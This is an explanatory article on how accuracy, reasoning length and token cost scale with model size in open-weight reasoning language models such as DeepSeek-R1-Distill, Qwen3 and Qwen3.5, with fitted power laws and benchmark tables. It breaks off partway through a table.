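# How accuracy and token cost grow with model size in reasoning language models

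## Parameters, reasoning modes and generated tokens

A large language model is a neural network that answers a question by continuing the text a few characters at a time. A reasoning language model first writes intermediate steps, which can be many times as long as the answer. Developers release reasoning models in sizes from under one billion learned weights to more than two trillion. A smaller model needs less computation for each piece of text, but it may write more text and answer fewer questions correctly. Which size reaches a given accuracy with less computation depends on how these effects balance.

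### Tokens, parameters and experts

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the Qwen3 vocabulary as 151,669 tokens. Qwen lists about 248,000 for the newer Qwen3.8. Models with different vocabularies can split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens, so token counts are more comparable within a family of models than across families.

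A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Model size usually means the number of parameters, N, typically given in billions (B).

To answer a question, the network first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache. It then computes, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, reading the cache instead of recomputing the earlier tokens. The loop ends when the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 10,000 runs of the network, or somewhat fewer with methods that draft several tokens at once. Here, "generated tokens" means everything the model writes for a question, including reasoning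 that the user never sees. Because each draw is random, the same question might produce 3,000 tokens in one answer and 9,000 in the next, so a model's token count is not very informative unless it is averaged over many answers.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits most of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3's two MoE models, a layer has 128 experts, and each token passes through 8 of them. An MoE model therefore has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, has 125B parameters in total and 6B active, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Many model names include both counts. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235B parameters in total and 22B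 active.

The total count determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count roughly determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Neither is directly comparable with the N of a dense model. The Qwen team found that its MoE base models could match dense models that activate about five times as many parameters, so the active count alone understates what an MoE model can do. The active count can also vary within a single model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model with 552B parameters in its main network, which activates 8B per token while reading a prompt and 16B while generating. Another 196B parameters are in a separate lookup memory.

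### How training produces long reasoning

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its weights private. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone could download. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1 scored on par with o1 on many reasoning and mathematics tests.

DeepSeek also published the recipe, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its simplest version, R1-Zero, starts from a base model that can only continue text and applies reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems with a definite result, or coding problems with test cases. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A fixed rule rewards each answer for being correct, and also for placing the reasoning between two set markers. The algorithm then scores every answer against its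 own group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the first kind more probable and the text of the second kind less so. (If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the question teaches nothing, so the useful questions are those the model sometimes solves.)

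This reward does not include length, but the answers still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and came to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The length of a model's reasoning therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on its size, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

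R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, followed by more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Most small reasoning models are made by distillation, a less expensive method. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them with reasoning, and fine-tuned existing small models to reproduce them token by token. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes in its comparison of open reasoning models that this step used no reinforcement learning. The resulting models imitate R1's text, so they also write long chains of reasoning.

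In a later variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. DeepSeek used this method to merge more than ten specialised teachers into each of its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Qwen used it to transfer reasoning from large models to small ones. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B went through the full training for both reasoning and direct answers. The sizes from 0.6B to 14B, and the 30B-A3B model, learned both modes from those two. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B therefore differ in how they were trained as well as in size.

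### Toggles, token budgets and effort settings

Users can control the amount of reasoning in three ways, and the three are easy to confuse.

A toggle turns reasoning on or off. When reasoning is off in Qwen3, the software begins the model's reply with an empty, closed reasoning block, which the model has learned to follow with an immediate answer. Reasoning mode and direct mode use the same weights, so any difference in accuracy comes from the mode.

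A token budget is a hard cap. When the reasoning reaches it, the software closes the reasoning block and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. Qwen3 supports this directly, but the distilled R1 models do not. For those models, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, let the reasoning finish, cut the text to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, and had the model answer from the shortened text. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) uses the same kind of cut, with budgets of up to 2,048 tokens. In those tests the model does not see its budget, so it starts reasoning as it would without a limit and can be cut off before it has made any progress. Accuracy at 512 tokens under this method is therefore measured on an interrupted long chain, and a model trained to finish within 512 tokens might well do better.

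Setting the reasoning budget to zero is not always the same as switching reasoning off. In *S1Arena-MM*, the two settings produce identical prompts for the Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models, the prompts differ by a line or a flag, and accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with a zero budget than with reasoning off.

Some small models need a token limit to stop reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never finished reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts, and that their scores fell to near zero without a limit. It used a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it calls arbitrary. Larger models in the same families stopped far more reliably, and the report guesses that the smallest ones had too little reinforcement learning on their own answers.

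An effort setting asks for more or less reasoning without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models offer low, medium and high; Qwen3.8-27B offers low, medium and xhigh. DeepSeek's description of V4.1-Flash shows how such a setting can work. The prompt states an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and during reinforcement learning the reward includes a penalty for length,

$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau},$$

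where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length, $C_{\max}$ the largest possible deduction, $k_0$ the penalty rate at the lowest effort level used in training, $b_{\min}$, and $\tau$ sets how fast the penalty fades as effort rises. If $\tau$ were 25, say, raising the effort from 50 to 75 would cut the penalty per token to 37 percent of its former value. DeepSeek compares each answer only with others at the same effort level, so a long high-effort answer never loses to a short low-effort one on length. The public settings low, high and max correspond to 50, 75 and 100.

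Qwen warns that low effort can increase the total number of tokens in tasks with many steps, because it can cause mistakes and retries. The provider of a hosted model can also change what it serves under the same name. In work for *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), researchers reran 20 earlier prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash through DeepSeek's own service, with the same settings, and got reasoning four to five times shorter on every problem. Downloaded weights do not change in this way, so claims about answer length are better based on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

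### The main open-weight families

Seven open-weight families supply most of the evidence on size and reasoning.

| Family | Developer, year | Dense sizes | MoE sizes (total, active) | Control of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | DeepSeek, 2025 | 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 70B | none | none built in |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | toggle, token budget |
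| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, 2026 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | toggle |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 7B, 32B | none | separate "Think" models |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, 2025 | none | 20B (21B, 3.6B active), 120B | effort setting |
| Gemma 4 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | E4B, 12B, 31B | 26B-A4B | toggle |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, 2026 | none | Flash 284B-A13B, Pro 1.6T-A49B | off, high, max |

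DeepSeek built the 8B and 70B models in the R1-Distill row on Meta's Llama models and the others on Qwen2.5, so going from 32B to 70B changes the starting model as well as the size.

Several of these families now have newer successors. According to Qwen's release list, Qwen3.8 came out in August 2026 as a dense 27B model and an MoE model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95B of them active. DeepSeek began serving V4.1-Flash that September. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tested other recent open models, including GLM 5.2 (744B), Kimi K2.6 (1.04T) and Inkling (975B), each in a single size. The older families are still in use, and gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 all appear in research from November 2026. The newest releases leave wide gaps between sizes, and Qwen3.8 has no model between 125B and 2.4T. Qwen3.5, with eight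 sizes from 0.8B to 397B, is the most recent family here with a full range of sizes, so the most detailed evidence on size comes from models at least a generation behind the best open ones.

### Accuracy, token counts and cost

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A model that answers 24 of 30 questions correctly scores 80 percent, and each question changes the score by more than three points. Accuracy also depends on the test procedure. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent with single answers and 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, which used roughly 16 times as many tokens. Hariri and colleagues argue that the prompt, sampling method, budget and stopping rule are all part of the system being tested.

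Two kinds of curve describe most of the trends. Under a power law, $y = C \cdot N^{\beta}$, doubling the parameter count $N$ multiplies $y$ by $2^{\beta}$; with $\beta = 0.5$, a model four times as large has twice the $y$. Under a logarithmic relation, $y = a + b \log N$, doubling $N$ adds a fixed amount to $y$: if a 4B model scores 60 percent and an 8B model 65, a 16B model should score 70. The variable can also be tokens. Bi and colleagues fit accuracy to the logarithm of the token budget, and on such a curve an extra token raises accuracy eight times as much at a budget of 31 as at 255. A logarithmic relation for accuracy can hold only over a limited range, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

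A Pareto frontier is the set of options that no alternative beats on both accuracy and cost. For example, if three models score 70 percent at 1 cent per question, 80 percent at 3 cents and 75 percent at 4 cents, only the first two are on the frontier. The second is both cheaper and more accurate than the third.

Comparisons of models should treat accuracy, generated tokens per question and cost per token separately. Multiplying the last two gives the cost of generating an answer, to which the prompt adds a little more. For example, a 4B reasoning model might cost 10 cents per million generated tokens and a 70B model in direct mode 1 dollar. If the small model writes 20,000 tokens for a typical question and the large one writes 800, an answer costs 0.2 cents from the small model and 0.08 cents from the large one. The small model costs a tenth as much per token but writes 25 times as many tokens,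 so its answers cost 2.5 times as much. If it scores 80 percent and the large model 70, both are on the Pareto frontier and the choice depends on how much a correct answer is worth. If both score 75 percent, the large model is the better choice because its answers cost less.

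## How accuracy grows with parameter count

Larger models in a family usually answer more questions correctly, but how many more depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. A test that every model passes or every model fails shows no benefit from size. The clearest measurements therefore come from tasks whose difficulty the experimenter can set.

### Sums of adjustable length

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 70B parameters, on four tasks:

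- Addition: sum $n$ whole numbers between 0 and 100.
- Brackets: decide whether a string of $n$ brackets, of three types, is properly nested.
- Parity: decide whether a string of $n$ binary digits has an even or odd number of ones.
- Index: return the element at a given position in a list of $n$ numbers.

A short program can generate and solve any number of these questions, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The team tested 12 values of $n$ from 2 to 500, with 100 random questions for each. A model could write up to 75,000 tokens, and its answer counted as wrong if it had not finished reasoning by then.

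Accuracy falls as $n$ grows. For each model, Laber and colleagues describe the fall with

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu},$$

where $p(n)$ is the probability of a correct answer to a question of size $n$, $p_0$ is that probability for a hypothetical question of size zero, and $p_\infty$ is the level that accuracy approaches on very long questions. On a yes-or-no task, a model that ends up guessing has a $p_\infty$ of about 50 percent. The remaining symbol, $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu), sets how quickly accuracy drops. Each time $n$ grows by $\nu$, the part of accuracy above $p_\infty$ shrinks to 37 percent of what it was. A larger $\nu$ means that the model can handle longer questions, so the team uses it as the measure of capability.

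Accuracy would decay exponentially with the length of a sum if every number in it carried the same small risk of a mistake that the model never corrects. The team's formula does not depend on this explanation, but the explanation helps interpret the values of $\nu$. A $\nu$ of 26 corresponds to a risk of nearly 4 percent per number, and a $\nu$ of 363 to about 0.3 percent.

To connect the five models, the team assumes a power law in the parameter count $N$,

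$$\nu = C\left(\frac{N}{\tilde N}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\tilde N$ is a reference size (the geometric mean of the five, about 12.7B), $C$ is the value of $\nu$ at that size, and $\beta$ is the exponent of interest. Each model may deviate somewhat from the law. For addition, at the sampling setting that DeepSeek recommends, $\beta$ came out at about 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.85. The estimate of $\nu$ rose from 26.4 at 1.5B to 363.5 at 70B. The law fits these end points well: the largest model has 46.7 times as many parameters as the smallest, $46.7^{0.69}$ is about 14, and the measured ratio is 13.8.

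With $\beta = 0.69$, doubling the parameters multiplies $\nu$ by 1.61, and doubling $\nu$ takes 2.7 times the parameters, so returns per parameter diminish. Each additional billion parameters adds about 7 to $\nu$ between 1.5B and 7B, but about 4 between 32B and 70B. Laber and colleagues suggest that the resource that matters, such as the network's width or depth, may grow more slowly than the parameter count. They also suggest that long problems draw on several abilities at once, and the slowest-growing one sets the limit. They found no comparable trend in the length of correct answers.

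### How smooth growth can look like a jump

Most benchmarks have a fixed difficulty, so they test the models at a single $n$. If $p_0 = 1$ and $p_\infty = 0$, then $p(n) = e^{-n/\nu}$. If the power law also passes through the estimate for the 1.5B model, accuracy on three fixed tests would be as follows.

| Parameters | $\nu$, estimated for each model | $\nu$, from the law | Sums of 10 numbers | Sums of 100 | Sums of 500 |
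|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.4 | 26 | 68% | 2% | 0% |
| 7B | 67 | 76 | 88% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 14B | 131 | 123 | 92% | 44% | 2% |
| 32B | 212 | 218 | 96% | 63% | 10% |
| 70B | 363.5 | 374 | 97% | 77% | 26% |

All three columns come from the same smooth growth in $\nu$, but the model size at which accuracy seems to jump depends on the length of the list. With 10 numbers there is no jump, because even the smallest model already gets most sums right. With 100 numbers, someone who tested only models up to 1.5B would conclude that these models cannot add long lists and that size makes no difference, but accuracy rises sharply by 7B. With 500 numbers, this rise would come somewhere above 14B.

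The formula also gives the size at which the apparent jump occurs. The slope of accuracy against the logarithm of $N$ is

$$\frac{dp}{d\ln N} = \beta\,\frac{n}{\nu}\,e^{-n/\nu},$$

which is largest where $\nu = n$, at an accuracy of 37 percent. Around that point, doubling the parameters adds about 17 percentage points. Far from it in either direction, doubling adds almost nothing. For sums of 100 numbers the steepest point is near 10B parameters, for sums of 500 near 107B, and for sums of 10 near 0.4B. (The last two lie outside the range of models tested.) When an ability seems to appear at a certain model size, that size may therefore reflect the difficulty of the test more than any change in the models.

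### Where the power law fits less well

Laber and colleagues fitted each of the four tasks in two ways, once with a single $p_\infty$ for all five models and once with a separate $p_\infty$ for each model. The single value predicted held-out results better for addition and index, while separate values predicted them much better for brackets and parity. For brackets and parity, the exponent lies between 0.57 and 0.75 with a single $p_\infty$, but drops to between 0.07 and 0.34 with separate values. With separate values, four of the six 95 percent intervals for the exponent (two tasks at three sampling settings) include zero.

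Both tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. On long strings of brackets, the larger models' accuracy was near that level, while the smaller models' accuracy was near zero because they often failed to give an answer. Much of the apparent gain in capability in the first fit comes from larger models finishing more often. Users would notice this benefit of size, but it does not mean that larger models check longer strings correctly. Under the better-fitting version, $\nu$ for brackets hardly changes between 7B and 70B.

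The index task has a different irregularity, in that the 14B model handled lists about twice as long as the 32B model did. At the recommended setting, $\nu$ was 202 at 7B, 615 at 14B, 287 at 32B and 679 at 70B. Because the family has only five models, this one exception widens the uncertainty considerably, and the 95 percent interval for $\beta$ on this task runs from 0.19 to 0.86.

The estimates of $\beta$ are below one on every task and at every setting, so the evidence for diminishing returns in this family is fairly consistent. The value of 0.69 is well supported only for addition.

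### Benchmark scores in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

Nobody can vary $n$ on ordinary benchmarks, and the questions differ in difficulty, so the closest thing to an experiment on model size is to give every model in a family the same test. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does this with the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Its scores are averages over 64 answers per question, with up to 38,912 tokens allowed for each answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller comparison, using three of the same model sizes and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

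| Qwen3 model, reasoning mode | AIME 2025, up to 38,912 tokens | AIME 2025, up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| 1.7B | 36.8% | |
| 4B | 65.6% | 30.0% |
| 8B | 67.3% | 33.3% |
| 14B | 70.4% | |
| 32B | 72.9% | |
| 235B-A22B | 81.5% | |

With the generous limit, accuracy rises by 50 points between 0.6B and 4B, or about 18 points per doubling. Between 4B and 32B it rises by only 7 points, or 2.4 per doubling. Accuracy is therefore not linear in the logarithm of $N$ from 0.6B to 32B. The 235B-A22B model scores almost 9 points above the 32B model, so accuracy has not reached a ceiling at 32B.

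With the tight token limit, most of the difference between sizes disappears. The 4B model scores 13 points higher than the 0.6B model instead of 50. Answers averaged between 7,291 and 7,737 tokens, close to the maximum, so many were probably cut off before the model reached a result. The smallest model lost nothing from this, presumably because few of its longer attempts would have succeeded anyway. The 0.6B, 4B and 8B models answered 5, 9 and 10 of the 30 questions correctly, so the 4B and 8B models differ by one question. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, the 4B model scored 92.0 percent and the 8B model 89.2. Experimenters who test reasoning models with a short limit, often to save money, can easily underestimate how much size improves accuracy.

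The Qwen3.5 results cover a wider range of sizes and harder tests. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. For most sizes, Qwen specifies the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are broader tests of academic knowledge and reasoning.

| Qwen3.5 model, reasoning mode | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 11.9% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| 2B | 51.6% | 66.5% | 37.5% |
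| 4B | 76.2% | 79.1% | 52.9% |
| 9B | 81.7% | 82.5% | 58.2% |
| 27B | 85.5% | 86.1% | 65.6% |
| 35B-A3B | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.4% |
| 122B-A10B | 86.6% | 86.7% | 67.1% |
| 397B-A17B | 88.4% | 87.8% | 70.4% |

Qwen reports a score of 11.9 percent for the 0.8B model on GPQA, the lowest in the table and less than half of the about 25 percent that guessing would give. The most likely explanation is that this model often gives no usable answer, as the small models in the brackets task did. The jump to 51.6 percent at 2B therefore probably comes from both greater skill at science and more finished answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

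Accuracy grows more slowly at larger model sizes. Qwen's largest model has 44 times as many parameters as the 9B model but scores only 6.7 points higher on GPQA. When scores are near the maximum, the error rate is more informative than accuracy. On GPQA, the error rate fell from 18.3 to 11.6 percent, a reduction of just over a third. On the February 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics tournament for school students, Qwen reports a score of 83.2 percent for the 9B model, and the largest model reached 94.8 percent. This gain of 11.6 points removes more than two thirds of the errors.

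Faulty questions can keep the highest achievable score on a benchmark below 100 percent, because making a model larger cannot gain it points on a question whose official answer is wrong. The 397B model scored 28.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 37.6 percent on a verified version.

Within one model family, accuracy can approach 100 percent as size grows on one task and stay near zero on a closely related one. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models without reasoning on counting the characters in a string. After seeing four examples, the 2B model was right 69.8 percent of the time, the 9B model 88.0 percent and the 27B model 95.8 percent. Another task was to copy the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The 9B and 27B models both scored 0.5 percent, and the 2B model got none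 of its 113 recorded attempts right, so results from this task alone would suggest that size has no effect. The best model tested, gpt-oss-20b in reasoning mode, scored 6.75 percent.

### Facts take up parameters

Accuracy on factual questions grows more regularly with parameter count than accuracy in the results above, where size mattered most for small models and long problems. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to very obscure ones, such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open-weight models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of parameter count. The line accounted for 91 percent of the variation between models, even though they came from 19 developers.

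Li's explanation is about storage. Suppose an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025. Identifying the year takes about 9 bits of information, since $2^9 = 512$. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such years, even if it stored nothing else. Better training cannot compress the fact much further, because the year cannot be inferred from the other facts the model stores.

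Accuracy grows logarithmically because of how often facts occur in the training text. A few facts appear very often, and a great many appear only once or twice. A model learns the frequent facts first, and each increase in capacity lets it learn some slightly rarer ones. Within any one tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in $\log N$. The seven curves are steepest at different model sizes, so their average is close to a straight line. A benchmark with only one tier would show a jump in accuracy, for the same reason that a test with sums of only one length would.

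Unlike factual recall, multi-step reasoning lets a model make up for having fewer parameters by taking more steps. A model that cannot add 100 numbers at once can add them two at a time and write down each subtotal. Training can also improve the procedure without adding parameters, for example by teaching the model to check its subtotals. But extra steps cannot recover a fact, such as a founding year, that the model did not store. Li found that factual scores among models of the same size rose by an average of 0.13 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase would have been ten times as large if the number of parameters needed to store factual knowledge had fallen as fast as the number needed to reach a given score on general benchmarks.

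Li filtered out questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which bigger models do better, so the fit is probably somewhat tighter than it would be on an unfiltered set. A 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, which Li cites, also supports the general relationship. It found the same logarithmic pattern for rare facts within a single older model family, BLOOM.

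Li also uses the line in reverse to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its score. These estimates are coarse, with a 90 percent range from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. They will be too low for models that refuse to answer some questions.

The Qwen results offer some support for treating factual knowledge separately from reasoning. On *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test built from statements of specialist knowledge, Qwen3 models in their default mode scored 16.0 percent at 0.6B, 18.3 at 1.7B, 23.6 at 4B and 37.3 at 32B. The 4B model reached 63 percent of the 32B model's score, compared with 90 percent on AIME 2025. But a later version of the 4B model with more reasoning training scored 33.5 percent. Either the test depends on reasoning more than its subject suggests, or the first version could not make full use of the knowledge it had stored.

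Two generations of Qwen make a better comparison. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reported that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B outperforms the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, and called this a clear sign that architecture, data and reinforcement learning matter more than size. In Qwen's published scores, the new model leads on GPQA (84.2 to 81.1 percent) and by 18 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The old model leads slightly on SuperGPQA (64.9 to 63.4) and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese academic exams (92.1 to 90.2). Better design and training seem to have made up for a sevenfold difference in size on reasoning and following instructions, but not quite on breadth of knowledge. The margins on the knowledge tests are small, but they are in the direction Li's account would predict.

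### What else changes along with size

In an ideal experiment, the models would differ only in their parameter count. None of these families comes close to that.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models switch from a Qwen base at 32B to a Llama base at 70B, which affects accuracy on some tests. The 70B model scored higher than the 32B model on AIME 2025 (56.3 percent against 49.6) but lower on AIME 2024 (70.0 against 72.6). It also scored 10 points lower on C-Eval, which is in Chinese, and 15 points lower on a version of AIME 2024 translated into 55 languages. Its Llama base was weaker in those languages, and having more than twice the parameters did not make up for this.

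For addition, the change of base model seems to matter little. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the four Qwen-based values of $\nu$ alone, from 26.4 at 1.5B to 212 at 32B, again gives an exponent of 0.69. This check is not fully independent, because the team estimated all five values jointly, which pulls them slightly toward a common line. DeepSeek also built its 1.5B and 7B models on versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, but used the general versions for the 14B and 32B models. The mathematical versions may have helped the small models with arithmetic, in which case the exponent for otherwise identical models would be somewhat higher.

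Distillation is a larger problem. The R1-Distill models all learned from the same teacher by the same method, but in Qwen3 the two largest models taught the smaller ones, so the training method changes with size. Qwen reports that distillation gave small models better scores than the full training procedure would have, with a tenth of the computing time. The flat stretch between 4B and 32B might therefore partly reflect smaller models nearly matching their 32B teacher. If each size had gone through the full training, the small models would probably have scored lower and the curve would have been steeper.

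Distillation cannot fully explain the slowdown, because Qwen3's base models, before any of this training, also improve more slowly as they get larger. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 32.4 percent at 0.6B, 43.5 at 1.7B, 54.1 at 4B, 60.8 at 8B and 62.0 at 14B. As on AIME, the gains shrink after 4B, but less abruptly.

Specialised training can offset a moderate difference in size. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained intensively on mathematics, averaged 59.6 percent over four mathematics benchmarks, while Qwen's 4B and 8B models averaged 62.4 and 61.9 percent. Differences between model families can be larger. On a SyntaxBench task of counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, gpt-oss-20b scored 89.0 percent, and no other model scored above 43.0 percent, including several with 27B to 32B parameters. A trend fitted across families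 therefore reflects differences in training as much as differences in size.

For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, it is not clear whether to measure size by total parameters or by the active parameters used for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 81.5 percent on AIME 2025, and the dense 32B model scored 72.9. Measured by active parameters, the MoE model is smaller than the dense one and far above the trend. Measured by total parameters, it is seven times as large and continues the slow rise from 4B to 32B of about 3 points per doubling. Total parameters predict factual scores better. Among the MoE models in Li's study, they accounted for 67 percent of the variation in these scores, compared with 41 percent for active parameters. This is expected if facts take up storage whether or not the model uses those parameters for a given token.

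Qwen3.5 allows a direct estimate of the dense size that an MoE model matches, because its 35B-A3B model scores between its dense 9B and 27B models on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Interpolating on the logarithm of size puts it level with a dense model of about 18B to 21B parameters on each test, which is six or seven times its active parameter count and a little over half its total. Alibaba kept the same proportions in Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights it released in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The ratio depends on how a family divides its parameters among experts, so it may not hold for models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which activates only 3 percent of its parameters for each token.

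## How answer length changes with parameter count

If larger models reasoned more briefly than smaller ones, their shorter answers would offset part of their higher cost per token. Laber and colleagues found no trend in answer length with size in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. But in *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that a 9B Qwen3.5 model's answers were 4.4 times as long as those of the largest model in that family. The two teams included different answers in their measurements and sampled from the models differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

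### Correct answers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill

Laber and colleagues took lengths from the same runs on adjustable tasks that they used for accuracy, but they counted tokens only in correct answers. For each model, they describe the average length with a power law in the question size $n$,

$$\ell(n) = A\left(\frac{n}{\tilde n}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\tilde n$ is the geometric mean of the 12 question sizes, about 118. $A$ is therefore the typical length of a correct answer to a question with about 118 items, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly answers grow with the question. On the index task (finding the element at a given position in a list), $\alpha$ was between 0.52 and 0.57 for all five models, so doubling the list makes a correct answer 1.43 to 1.48 times as long. For the 70B model, the formula gives about 1,200 tokens for a list of 10 numbers and 9,300 for a list of 500.

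A further power law, $A = C\,(N/\tilde N)^{\beta_A}$, relates answer length $A$, in tokens, to the parameter count $N$. A negative $\beta_A$ would mean that larger models write shorter answers. On the index task, the estimate of $\beta_A$ was −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.32 to 0.25. The table gives $A$ for each model and task at the recommended sampling setting.

| Parameters | Addition | Brackets | Index | Parity |
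|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15,319 | 3,919 | 4,720 | 8,285 |
| 7B | 3,301 | 4,168 | 1,820 | 4,890 |
| 14B | 11,628 | 5,346 | 3,544 | 6,480 |
| 32B | 4,468 | 5,189 | 2,171 | 1,444 |
| 70B | 9,031 | 6,129 | 4,372 | 7,653 |
| $\beta_A$ (95% interval) | −0.07 (−0.50 to 0.41) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.25) | −0.03 (−0.32 to 0.25) | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.21) |

Answer length varies greatly between models, but mostly shows no consistent trend with parameter count. On addition, the 14B model writes 3.5 times as much as the 7B model and 2.6 times as much as the 32B model. Differences between the base models do not explain this variation well, since the 1.5B and 7B models both start from mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 and their answer lengths still differ by a factor of 4.6.

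The intervals are wide because the data are scattered and cover only five models. Over the 47-fold range of model sizes, an exponent of −0.32 would make the 70B model's answers less than a third as long as the 1.5B model's, and an exponent of 0.25 would make them 2.6 times as long. The intervals for addition and parity include exponents that would make them a seventh as long. The study therefore did not detect a trend, but the intervals are too wide to show that length stays constant.

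Some of the estimates also rest on few answers. The 1.5B model gets almost no sums of 100 numbers right, so its figure of 15,319 tokens for a sum of 118 numbers is largely an extrapolation.

Larger models write somewhat longer answers on the brackets task, which gives the most precise estimate. Most of their answers mention a stack, the standard way to check nesting one bracket at a time. Smaller models mention it less often, and they can still get a yes-or-no question right with a shorter, less careful attempt. This might explain the small difference in length.

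### All answers in Qwen3.5

OckBench has 200 questions: 100 in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science. Du and colleagues ran a varied set of models on a larger pool of questions from existing benchmarks and kept those with an average accuracy between 10 and 90 percent. From these, they chose the questions on which the models' token counts varied most, to expose differences in efficiency.

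The tested models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The token counts include reasoning and final answers, whether the answer was right or wrong. OckBench ranks 37 models and settings from many developers, but only comparisons within a family, such as its four Qwen3.5 models, are very informative about the effect of size.

| Qwen3.5 model | All questions | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
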